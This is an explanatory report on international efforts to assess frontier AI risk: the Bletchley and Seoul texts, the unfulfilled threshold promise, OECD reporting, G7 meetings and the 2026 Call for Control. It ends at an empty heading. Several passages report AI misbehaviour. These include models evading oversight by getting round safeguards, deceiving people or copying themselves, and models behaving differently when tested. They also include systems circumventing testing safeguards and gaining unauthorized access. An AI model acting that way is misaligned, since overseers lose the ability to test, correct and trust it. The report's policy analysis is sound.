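# International agreements on assessing the risks of frontier AI: commitments, participants, methods and precedents

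## What is a frontier AI risk assessment, and why would states agree on one?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks, whereas earlier AI systems did one. A frontier AI risk assessment identifies the harms such a model could cause, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. The companies that build the models do most of this work. Since 2023, groups of governments have promised in public declarations to do parts of it together, including setting shared limits for severe risk and testing models jointly.

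Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, so one that needed close scrutiny in 2023 may be unremarkable now, and the agreements do not all define the frontier in the same way. Engineers and regulators developed risk assessment long before frontier AI existed, in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where accidents kill people, and most of its vocabulary comes from those industries.

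### The steps of an assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. This means an assessor decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable, names a harm and traces how the model could cause it, estimates its likelihood and severity, compares the result with the limit, and chooses safeguards. A cyberattack is a good example because *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) works through one numerically.

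The example harm is ransomware. Criminals break into a company's network, copy its files, encrypt the originals, and demand money both for the key and for keeping the copies private. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims are firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The case has to be this narrow because nobody can quantify "cyber harm" in general.

Next comes the path to the harm. The gang must get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, run its own code, gain administrator rights, find the valuable files, spread to other machines, copy the data out and encrypt what is left. Murray and colleagues assume that a failure at any step ends the attack. They first estimate each step for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help: a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running code, 70% of gaining administrator rights, and so on through nine uncertain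 steps. Multiplied together, these give a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected damage is then a simple product:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the $0.8 million is the victim's recovery costs. The ransom adds about $165,000 on average, because only about three in ten victims pay.

An AI model could change any of these numbers. This effect is called uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other available means. To estimate it, assessors use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Murray and colleagues took two sets of hacking tasks, one of puzzles and one of real software flaws, and asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. They also had a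 language model simulate five different experts so they could cover more cases. For attackers using the best AI of autumn 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage ranged from about $9 million to $1.75 billion, and the human experts expected considerably larger increases than the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The wide range supports that caution, but the exercise does show which steps experts disagree about. For instance, they were sharply divided on whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

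An evaluation is therefore one input to a risk assessment. (The standards use "risk evaluation" differently, to mean comparing a risk with a limit.) Evaluations can also mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search which finds no dangerous behaviour does not prove the risk is low, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

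If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, vet its users, watch for misuse or hold back the release. Then it has to estimate the risk again, because the public bears whatever risk remains after the safeguards. At present the developer usually judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking such decisions before a release.

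### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The limit can take two forms, and much of the argument about international rules depends on which one a text means. A risk threshold is a level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity of harm, above which a model should not be developed or released without further safeguards. American aviation has had a risk threshold for decades. Ziosi and colleagues report that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a decision.

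Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sets a risk threshold of $20 million a year in added damage from the ransomware attacks above. A new model raises the gangs' chance of getting into a network from 60% to 75% and changes nothing else. The chance of a complete attack rises from 6.4% to 8%, and the expected damage rises from $102 million to $128 million. The added damage is about $26 million, which is $6 million over the threshold. If the developer then vets its users well enough to shut out half of the gangs, the added damage falls to about $13 million and the model meets the threshold.

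A capability threshold for the same model could be the ability to write a working exploit for a newly published software flaw without expert help. Vetting users doesn't change the model's abilities, so the model meets the threshold both before and after the vetting. Meeting the threshold triggers a response fixed in advance, perhaps the same vetting, and nobody has to calculate how much damage the response prevents.

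Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes their safety policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a listed safeguard follows if a model passes a defined capability level in some field. These thresholds are practical because capabilities are easier to test than risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, although they are an imperfect proxy for it. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never measures risk cannot know whether its safeguards are sufficient. Their criticism is fair, but their own estimates show why developers have not switched, since nobody can apply a limit of $20 million to a figure that might be $9 million or $1.75 billion.

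A limit shared by several countries must also be one that their evaluators would apply consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Capability thresholds currently come closer to this than risk thresholds do, but a rough estimate of risk can help determine where to set a capability threshold.

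### Declarations, treaties, standards and pledges

Most of the international texts on frontier AI are political declarations, which leaders or ministers publicly endorse for their governments but which create no duties under international law. A government that later ignores one may lose credibility, but it breaks no law. The verbs usually show that a text is a political declaration. In the statement that appears alongside *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the European Union use "affirm", "recognize" and "plan to", but never "shall". Officials and journalists often write that countries "signed" such a declaration, which causes confusion because the signature has no legal effect.

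Endorsement is also quick and can continue after a text is published. When Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed it, and the text invited other leaders to add their names. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

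A treaty binds states in international law once they have consented to it. By signing, a state normally shows only that it intends to join, but in the meantime it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It formally consents by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. A treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it, which can take years. The ministers in Seoul referred to the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, which AI models could help people make. Both conventions predate frontier AI and contain no rules for testing models.

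Technical standards are documents in which expert bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set out how to do something. Companies follow them voluntarily, but a law or contract can make them compulsory, giving them force that a declaration lacks. ISO has standards for managing risk from AI, but Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO wrote them largely with narrow systems in mind, before general-purpose models arrived.

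Companies can also make their own promises. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated the safety policies that such promises call for. A company can usually revise a voluntary pledge, unless a law has since made its contents mandatory.

### The case for acting jointly

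An AI model developed in one country can contribute to harm in others. Murray and colleagues describe one ransomware group, Ghost, that broke into organisations in more than 70 countries. When criminals use AI in such attacks, the developer, the criminals and the victims may be in three different countries, and the victims' government may have no authority over the developer.

Few governments could do the assessment alone. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of at least two rounds, which takes weeks or months. It would make little sense for dozens of countries to repeat this for every new model, and most could not, because they have neither the specialists nor a developer in their territory that they could require to give access. The *Call for Control* therefore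 asks that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

Common methods would also make results comparable. Developers often report marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues found that they measure it against different baselines: human performance, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. If every company compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. No company has much reason to adopt a stricter baseline alone, because doing so would make its product look worse than its rivals'.

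Another worry is that developers might move to countries with laxer rules. This has limits, because a company that wants customers in a large market has to meet that market's rules wherever it trains its models. The worry is more serious for models released for anyone to download, because copies can spread across borders.

### The case against

Governments protect their right to decide what companies may do on their territory. The Seoul texts reflect this throughout. Ministers accept a role in managing frontier risks "in our respective jurisdictions" and plan to share test data "as appropriate". Each government makes the final decision on how much risk to accept.

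Secrecy is harder to overcome. A thorough test of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking produces instructions that no government wants to circulate, and developers fear exposing their trade secrets. Access can also depend on politics. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the United States had asked its developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and dropped the request only in October 2026. Even an ally with one of the best-known testing bodies could evidently lose early access to American models at the US government's request.

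Commercial and strategic rivalry is a major reason states are reluctant to agree on common rules. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), leaders who want global controls say Washington is reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives American growth. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he hears the American president treat beating China as the only thing that matters. Washington would no doubt describe its policy differently, but the fear that common rules would slow domestic firms while foreign ones press ahead is real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this thinking leaves every major power professing support for "responsible AI" while concrete constraints are delayed or weakened.

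*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise. It uses a table of payoffs to describe two countries deciding whether to race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The racer gets less than 5 because it too has to live with a dangerous technology built in a hurry. With these payoffs, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But the payoffs are assumptions, and a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so it will first want evidence that its rival will hold back too. Assessments that both sides trust could supply some of that evidence.

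A government with no interest in an AI race might still want to wait for better evidence before agreeing to rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. An international agreement makes this dilemma harder because many governments must consent before a mistake can be corrected. This is a stronger objection to fixed limits than to shared test methods, which experts can revise as they learn.

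### The main texts and meetings since 2023

- October 2023: the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, publishes the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- November 2023: governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, adopt the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- 21 May 2024: leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopt the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science.
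- 21 May 2024: developers make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- 22 May 2024: ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopt the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which covers thresholds for severe risk.
- November 2024: government testing bodies found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed.
- February 2025: the AI Action Summit in Paris produces a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
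- February 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report* appears, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India.
- June 2026: G7 leaders meet the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian, France.
- July 2026: the United Nations opens its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to which it convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).
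- 21 September 2026: leaders publish the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release and raises the idea of an international institution.

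## What did governments promise about thresholds for severe risk?

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to identify the points at which the risks of frontier AI become severe. This plan went further than anything governments had endorsed at the first summit six months earlier. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. No proposals appeared by then, and in January 2026 governments had still not agreed on a common set of thresholds.

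### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) in Britain in November 2023. They defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

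Their agenda has two parts. The first is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" matters because it means each country would write its own policy, even though they would pool their evidence. They would cooperate "as appropriate" and accepted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The governments use almost the same wording when they discuss how to classify risks. The second part also covers evaluation metrics and testing tools, so countries kept the freedom to measure differently.

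The declaration does not use the word "threshold". A government could endorse it and still decide alone which risks were severe, whether to set a limit, and what to do about a model that exceeded it.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows that participants had discussed thresholds, though. Some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, perhaps only once it reaches certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before deployment. Another suggestion was that governments could set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise", which is closer to a risk threshold because it limits the frequency of failure. Britain listed both among the more ambitious policies that later summits should take up. However, the summary commits only the chair, and it doesn't record which governments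 liked these ideas.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

Governments at the Seoul summit made their promise about thresholds in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from a larger group of governments adopted on 22 May 2024. This text is easy to confuse with the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the day before. The leaders supported the new AI safety institutes and called for national rules that can work together, but they made no promise about thresholds. Both texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*.

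In the safety section of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers acknowledge that they have a role, together with companies, academics and others, "in identifying thresholds" at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. At the end of the statement, they "plan to collaborate" to identify such thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit.

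This language is cautious even for a political declaration. A government that plans to collaborate can keep its word by attending meetings, and it can miss an ambition without breaking a promise. Even full success would have produced only proposals for ministers to consider, which each government could still have rejected.

The ministers planned to define both kinds of threshold. Their phrase "level of risk" describes a risk threshold, while defining capabilities that could pose severe risks leads to a capability threshold. They considered how severe the risk would be before any safeguards, so a threshold of this kind shows when a model needs safeguards, but not when the remaining risk is too high to release it. The AI companies' pledge, made a day earlier, went further on this point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes the companies as promising thresholds at which severe risks, "unless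 adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

The ministers gave two examples of severe risk:

- A model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
- A model could evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without human approval.

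The ministers' examples omit nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyberattacks, although governments had singled out cybersecurity at Bletchley. The first example depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", because a textbook or a search engine also gives some help. The ministers did not define the word, and deciding how much help counts as meaningful would have been a large part of setting a threshold.

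The UK government's press release of 22 May 2024, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described a stronger commitment than the ministers' statement did. It said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the statement never applied the word "shared" to thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", and "set" is stronger than the statement's "identify". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further and described the countries as setting "red lines", though the article also noted that the statement "lacked specificity". Britain co-hosted the summit, so its reading is decent evidence of what the hosts wanted, but the other governments had endorsed only the statement's weaker wording.

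### From Seoul to Paris

The ministers had given themselves less than nine months. The publicly visible work took place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that produces policy research and guidelines. In July 2024, the OECD and several partner organisations opened a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, and 45 people took part.

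OECD staff and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, also surveyed experts. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56 on average). They tended to reject a single risk threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues had started from the problem that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate", and they found that the experts had no consensus on how to justify a specific one. The paper came out in August 2025, half a year after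 the Paris summit, but the OECD had presented the survey shortly before the summit.

That presentation opened the event that came closest to fulfilling the Seoul plan. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session at a university campus outside Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ministers' ambition as background. Specialists in nuclear safety and aviation spoke alongside people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the British institute. No minister was listed as a speaker. The first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", so participants were still debating whether thresholds were a good idea when proposals for them were already due.

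The organisers' account of the session has the same title as the 2024 paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The organisers proposed no threshold in it. It ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and an email address for researchers who want to help. The organisers wrote that the discussions in Paris had "started this urgent process".

The summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In the version the Council of the European Union sent to member governments on 7 February, participants praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They do not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of human oversight. The word "risks" appears in only one sentence, which is about the integrity of information. The practical measures are a platform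 for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs.

*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the summit's final text was identical to the draft the newsletter had leaked a week earlier. The article concludes that the summit "ignored" the Seoul promises "entirely". That is accurate for the text, which Britain and the United States both declined to sign, but slightly unfair to the summit as a whole, since it had an official side event on thresholds.

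### The texts since Paris

States have not achieved what they set out to do in Seoul. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds available in January 2026 and found no "authoritative and universally accepted set" that did what the ministers had described. It called the thresholds governments had put forward "vague or high-level". Most existing thresholds were in companies' safety policies.

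The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not return to the subject. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by India's embassy in Belgrade, the participants set out seven themes, including access to computing resources, skills and energy efficiency. In the section on security, they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and a collection of shared tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses the word "risk". Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that critics found the text too generic to protect the public. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, the most for any of the summit texts, and it was easy to endorse because it required so little of them.

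In the autumn of 2026 some governments returned to frontier risks. Stanciuc reported that September's Call for Control included mandatory testing. Such testing would need a criterion for failing, so a government that acts on the call will have to decide, alone or with others, what counts as too dangerous. On 10 November the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the 2025 summit statement. The governments behind it call the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global" and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

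### Why the proposals never came

Most commentators blame politics. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli describes a deliberate turn from safety towards adoption and investment. The French government used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment in AI, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence institute RUSI. He says that the organisers had "excised" risk from the discussion and that companies presented their safety policies in hotels around the city. Some of the people who had made the promise had also left office. Britain had changed government in July 2024, and Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit.

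All this explains why the Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds, but it explains less convincingly why nobody had drafted any. France had already renamed the meeting by the time ministers met in Seoul, and they used the new name, "AI Action Summit", when they set their deadline. The OECD was still surveying experts on what qualities a threshold should have until mid-October 2024, before the American election. Proposals that several governments could accept were unlikely to follow within four months, whoever was in power.

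People working on thresholds tend to give weak science as the explanation. The ministers had acknowledged a need for more data. At the OECD session, some participants pointed out that frontier models are new, keep changing and have a short record of accidents. They added that general-purpose systems can cause harm in too many ways for the total to be easily estimated. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when engineers began to discuss thresholds for it. In the survey, respondents from outside the private sector agreed fairly strongly (1.46) that the limits of today's evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set, while those in the private sector agreed only mildly (0.67).

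These difficulties are a good reason not to have published a numerical risk threshold, but they don't explain the lack of any proposal, because several companies wrote capability thresholds with the same science. Jackson and colleagues collected the ones for cyberattacks. Amazon's applies when a model would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, counts a model as critical if, among other things, it cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" for harm at "severe scale", but doesn't define how much is sufficient. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds like these because they are based on thin evidence and lack a specific account of how an attack would happen. Even so, governments could have proposed similar drafts, and the ministers had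 promised only proposals.

Another problem was that nobody was responsible for developing the thresholds. The Seoul ministers looked forward to both the threshold proposals and the final version of the first international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit. Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the report's writing group, with an advisory panel from the participating countries, and the report came out shortly before the summit. The ministers named no chair, lead country or secretariat for the thresholds. The two tasks are not entirely comparable, since a scientific report can describe disagreements while a common threshold requires governments to agree on how much risk they accept. But an appointed group would at least have had to publish a draft or explain why it had none.

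Responsibility can be unclear within a single government too, even in Britain, which had done more than almost any other country to promote the Seoul promise. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the technology department whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan described his department's role as promoting responsible AI innovation and uptake. He said responsibility for the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "including defining thresholds for harm", lay with a combination of bodies.

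In practice the companies have set the thresholds. Donelan had said in Seoul that companies would decide when not to release a model and countries would decide when a risk becomes severe, but only the companies' part of this plan produced anything. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 how Britain would hold companies to their Seoul pledges, the government answered that it expected them to keep their word and that its AI institute was discussing their safety policies with them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Earlier that year, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* had described the ministers' statement as a sign that regulators wanted to challenge the industry's self-imposed limits. The experts in the OECD survey rated leaving thresholds to companies alone lower than any other statement (−1.43), and they did not want governments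 to set them alone either (−0.42). The companies' thresholds probably didn't cause the governments' failure to set their own, but they made it less noticeable, because thresholds of some kind did exist.

### Did the promise have any effect?

Some writers give the Seoul texts considerable credit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says the effort to define intolerable risks from AI began with the ministers' statement and the companies' commitments, and that the companies' policies followed. Peter Wildeford, a commentator on AI policy, harshly criticized the Paris summit, but in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* he praised the new safety commitments that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had made ahead of it.

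Many companies published their safety policies before the Paris summit, as they had pledged to do. The timing therefore mostly suggests that their own pledge had an effect, and it is hard to show that the ministers' statement added any pressure. The practice also predates the Seoul summit, since seven developers had published safety policies at the British government's request before the Bletchley summit.

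The ministers' statement influenced research more clearly. The OECD and the British institute cited it when they brought nuclear, aviation and AI specialists together, and Schuett and colleagues gave it as one reason to study thresholds. Jackson and colleagues used its wording as a standard and found that existing thresholds don't meet it. The statement's list of dangers has had less influence. Participants in the OECD session observed that developers often set thresholds for weapons, for models acting autonomously and for cyberattacks, which the ministers had left off their list.

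## What have governments promised about testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting?

Governments have agreed more easily on testing and reporting than on thresholds, because they can support testing and reporting without saying how much risk they accept. The G7 started in 2023 with a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and later invited them to publicly describe their risk practices. In September 2026, a larger group of leaders called for mandatory testing before release. Seven weeks later, governments and companies promised outside evaluation, published findings and ways to shut models down. None of these promises is legally binding, and several are worded so loosely that a signatory could comply without changing what it does.

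### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The resulting code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI contains 11 actions on matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations applied the code, as *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains.

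The OECD piloted its reporting framework in mid-2024 and opened it in February 2025. Participating organisations answer standard questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists seven topics: identifying and evaluating risks, managing them and keeping information secure, transparency, governance and incident management, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Bengio and colleagues call the framework the first international one for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI.

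The questions are about procedures. A company can answer them by describing how it tests its models and handles incidents, without reporting any particular model's test results or disclosing that an incident has happened.

In April 2025 the OECD published reports from 19 organisations. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese technology companies and a preparatory school among them, but not Meta. A year later the number had risen only to 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, an AI policy organisation that belongs to the process's community of supporters.

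The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with simpler questions and separate versions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, 31 organisations had published reports under version 2.0 by 2 October, including seven Japanese companies, the same number as in the first round.

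The rise from 19 to 31 is a poor measure of reporting on frontier AI. For assessing severe risks, a report from one of the few companies training the most capable models is far more useful than a dozen from companies that use them. The OECD designed version 2.0 partly to attract small and medium-sized businesses, and the organisations that pledged to report include the fashion retailer Zalando and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The May list also included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic or Google, which had both reported in the first round.

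### What the company reports contain

The OECD (2025) concluded from the early reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations, and the OECD describes the findings as preliminary.

Larger companies tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller ones looked at risks in their own industry. Every organisation reported several layers of protection, such as safeguards in the model and monitoring during use. More organisations were using AI tools to test other AI systems. Companies that sell to consumers often publish documents about their models' limits and risks, whereas those that sell to other businesses often share this information only with clients. A minority of organisations had outside auditors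 or expert panels check their risk management.

All of this is self-reported, and organisations that volunteer to report probably have more to show than those that don't. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, cites a less favourable review of the first round, in which Bogen and colleagues found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. *Unmitigated?* adds that a company could describe its risk management process without naming any of the AI risks it faces or explaining how it reduces them.

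Two developers could both report that they "conduct adversarial testing before release", meaning that testers try to make the model misbehave. Readers couldn't tell from this whether a developer had spent three months checking whether its model helps with biological weapons or an afternoon checking whether its chatbot uses profanity. *Unmitigated?* credits version 2.0 with improvements, and recommends that frameworks require companies to link each risk to the measures that address it. Lists of such measures already exist, such as the 72 subcategories of practices in the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Reports that followed one list could be compared across companies and from year to year.

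The organisations found the exercise useful for internal coordination and for working out who was responsible for what. This benefit is separate from giving governments the information they would need to judge a model.

### The G7 in 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris, under France's 2026 presidency, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0. In their *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), they praised the revised framework and warned that criminals or hostile states might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Their only examples of risks from the technology itself were design flaws and security vulnerabilities. On the problem that Bogen and colleagues had found in the company reports, the ministers promised only to start discussions, with the OECD and members of the Network of government testing bodies, aimed at "improving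 mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks".

When G7 leaders met at Évian on 15 June, they faced a more immediate dispute, mainly over who could use American models. Anthropic had just cut off access to its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the American government had barred foreigners from using them on security grounds. The leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". Such restrictions can also keep foreign institutes from testing the models.

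In their closing statement, G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They were most specific about banking, asking financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks of frontier models, and finance ministers and central bank governors to examine the effects on the financial sector, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

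The digital ministers met again, online, on 20 October. France issued the result as a chair's statement, a form in which the presidency gives its own account of a discussion and does not need every member to agree to the wording. 春夏冬 describes it from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The chair divided the risks of frontier models into two groups:

- Risks that come from the models: cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it.
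- Risks that come from people who misuse the models, for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

The notable addition is loss of control, which the ministers had not mentioned in May. They also discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. According to the chair, G7 members need a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. They would mostly use existing bodies and frameworks, such as the Network, the OECD, international standards organisations and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Developers would cooperate voluntarily.

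The chair also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group. G7 work on AI security is split between four channels: a digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and one that reports to foreign ministries. If a model turned out to be able to break into banks and power grids, all four would have a part in the response without any of them being in charge. A high-level group could connect them, but the ministers only considered it alongside other options and did not decide to create it.

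Canada seems to have wanted something more ambitious. A month earlier, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he was talking to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Whether either idea goes further will depend partly on the United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

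### The Call for Control

The leaders' Call for Control of 21 September said that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". It named no company or model and described no incident in detail.

The text, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is barely a page long. It says companies should develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including through shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution.

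The demand about access is the most useful part for people who test models. Independent evaluation means testing by a party that can choose its methods and report its findings without the developer's undue influence. An outsider who can only type questions into the public version of a model will learn much less than one who can switch off its safeguards or see how it behaves with better tools. Under the leaders' standard, access is sufficient only if it lets evaluators assess the risks. The leaders didn't say who would decide whether access is sufficient when the evaluator and the developer disagree.

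The word "mandatory" is harder to interpret. The leaders demanded that companies include mandatory testing in protocols they would write for themselves, but a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. Only a law can do that, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. The most natural reading is that they would support such a law, but a government could also endorse the text and wait for the industry to act.

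The leaders also did not define a serious incident or say whether companies would report incidents to their own government, several governments or the public. The definition matters because a rule covering only products on the market could miss incidents that happen during testing, and one of the leaders' own examples was systems that get around testing safeguards.

### The Paris Call

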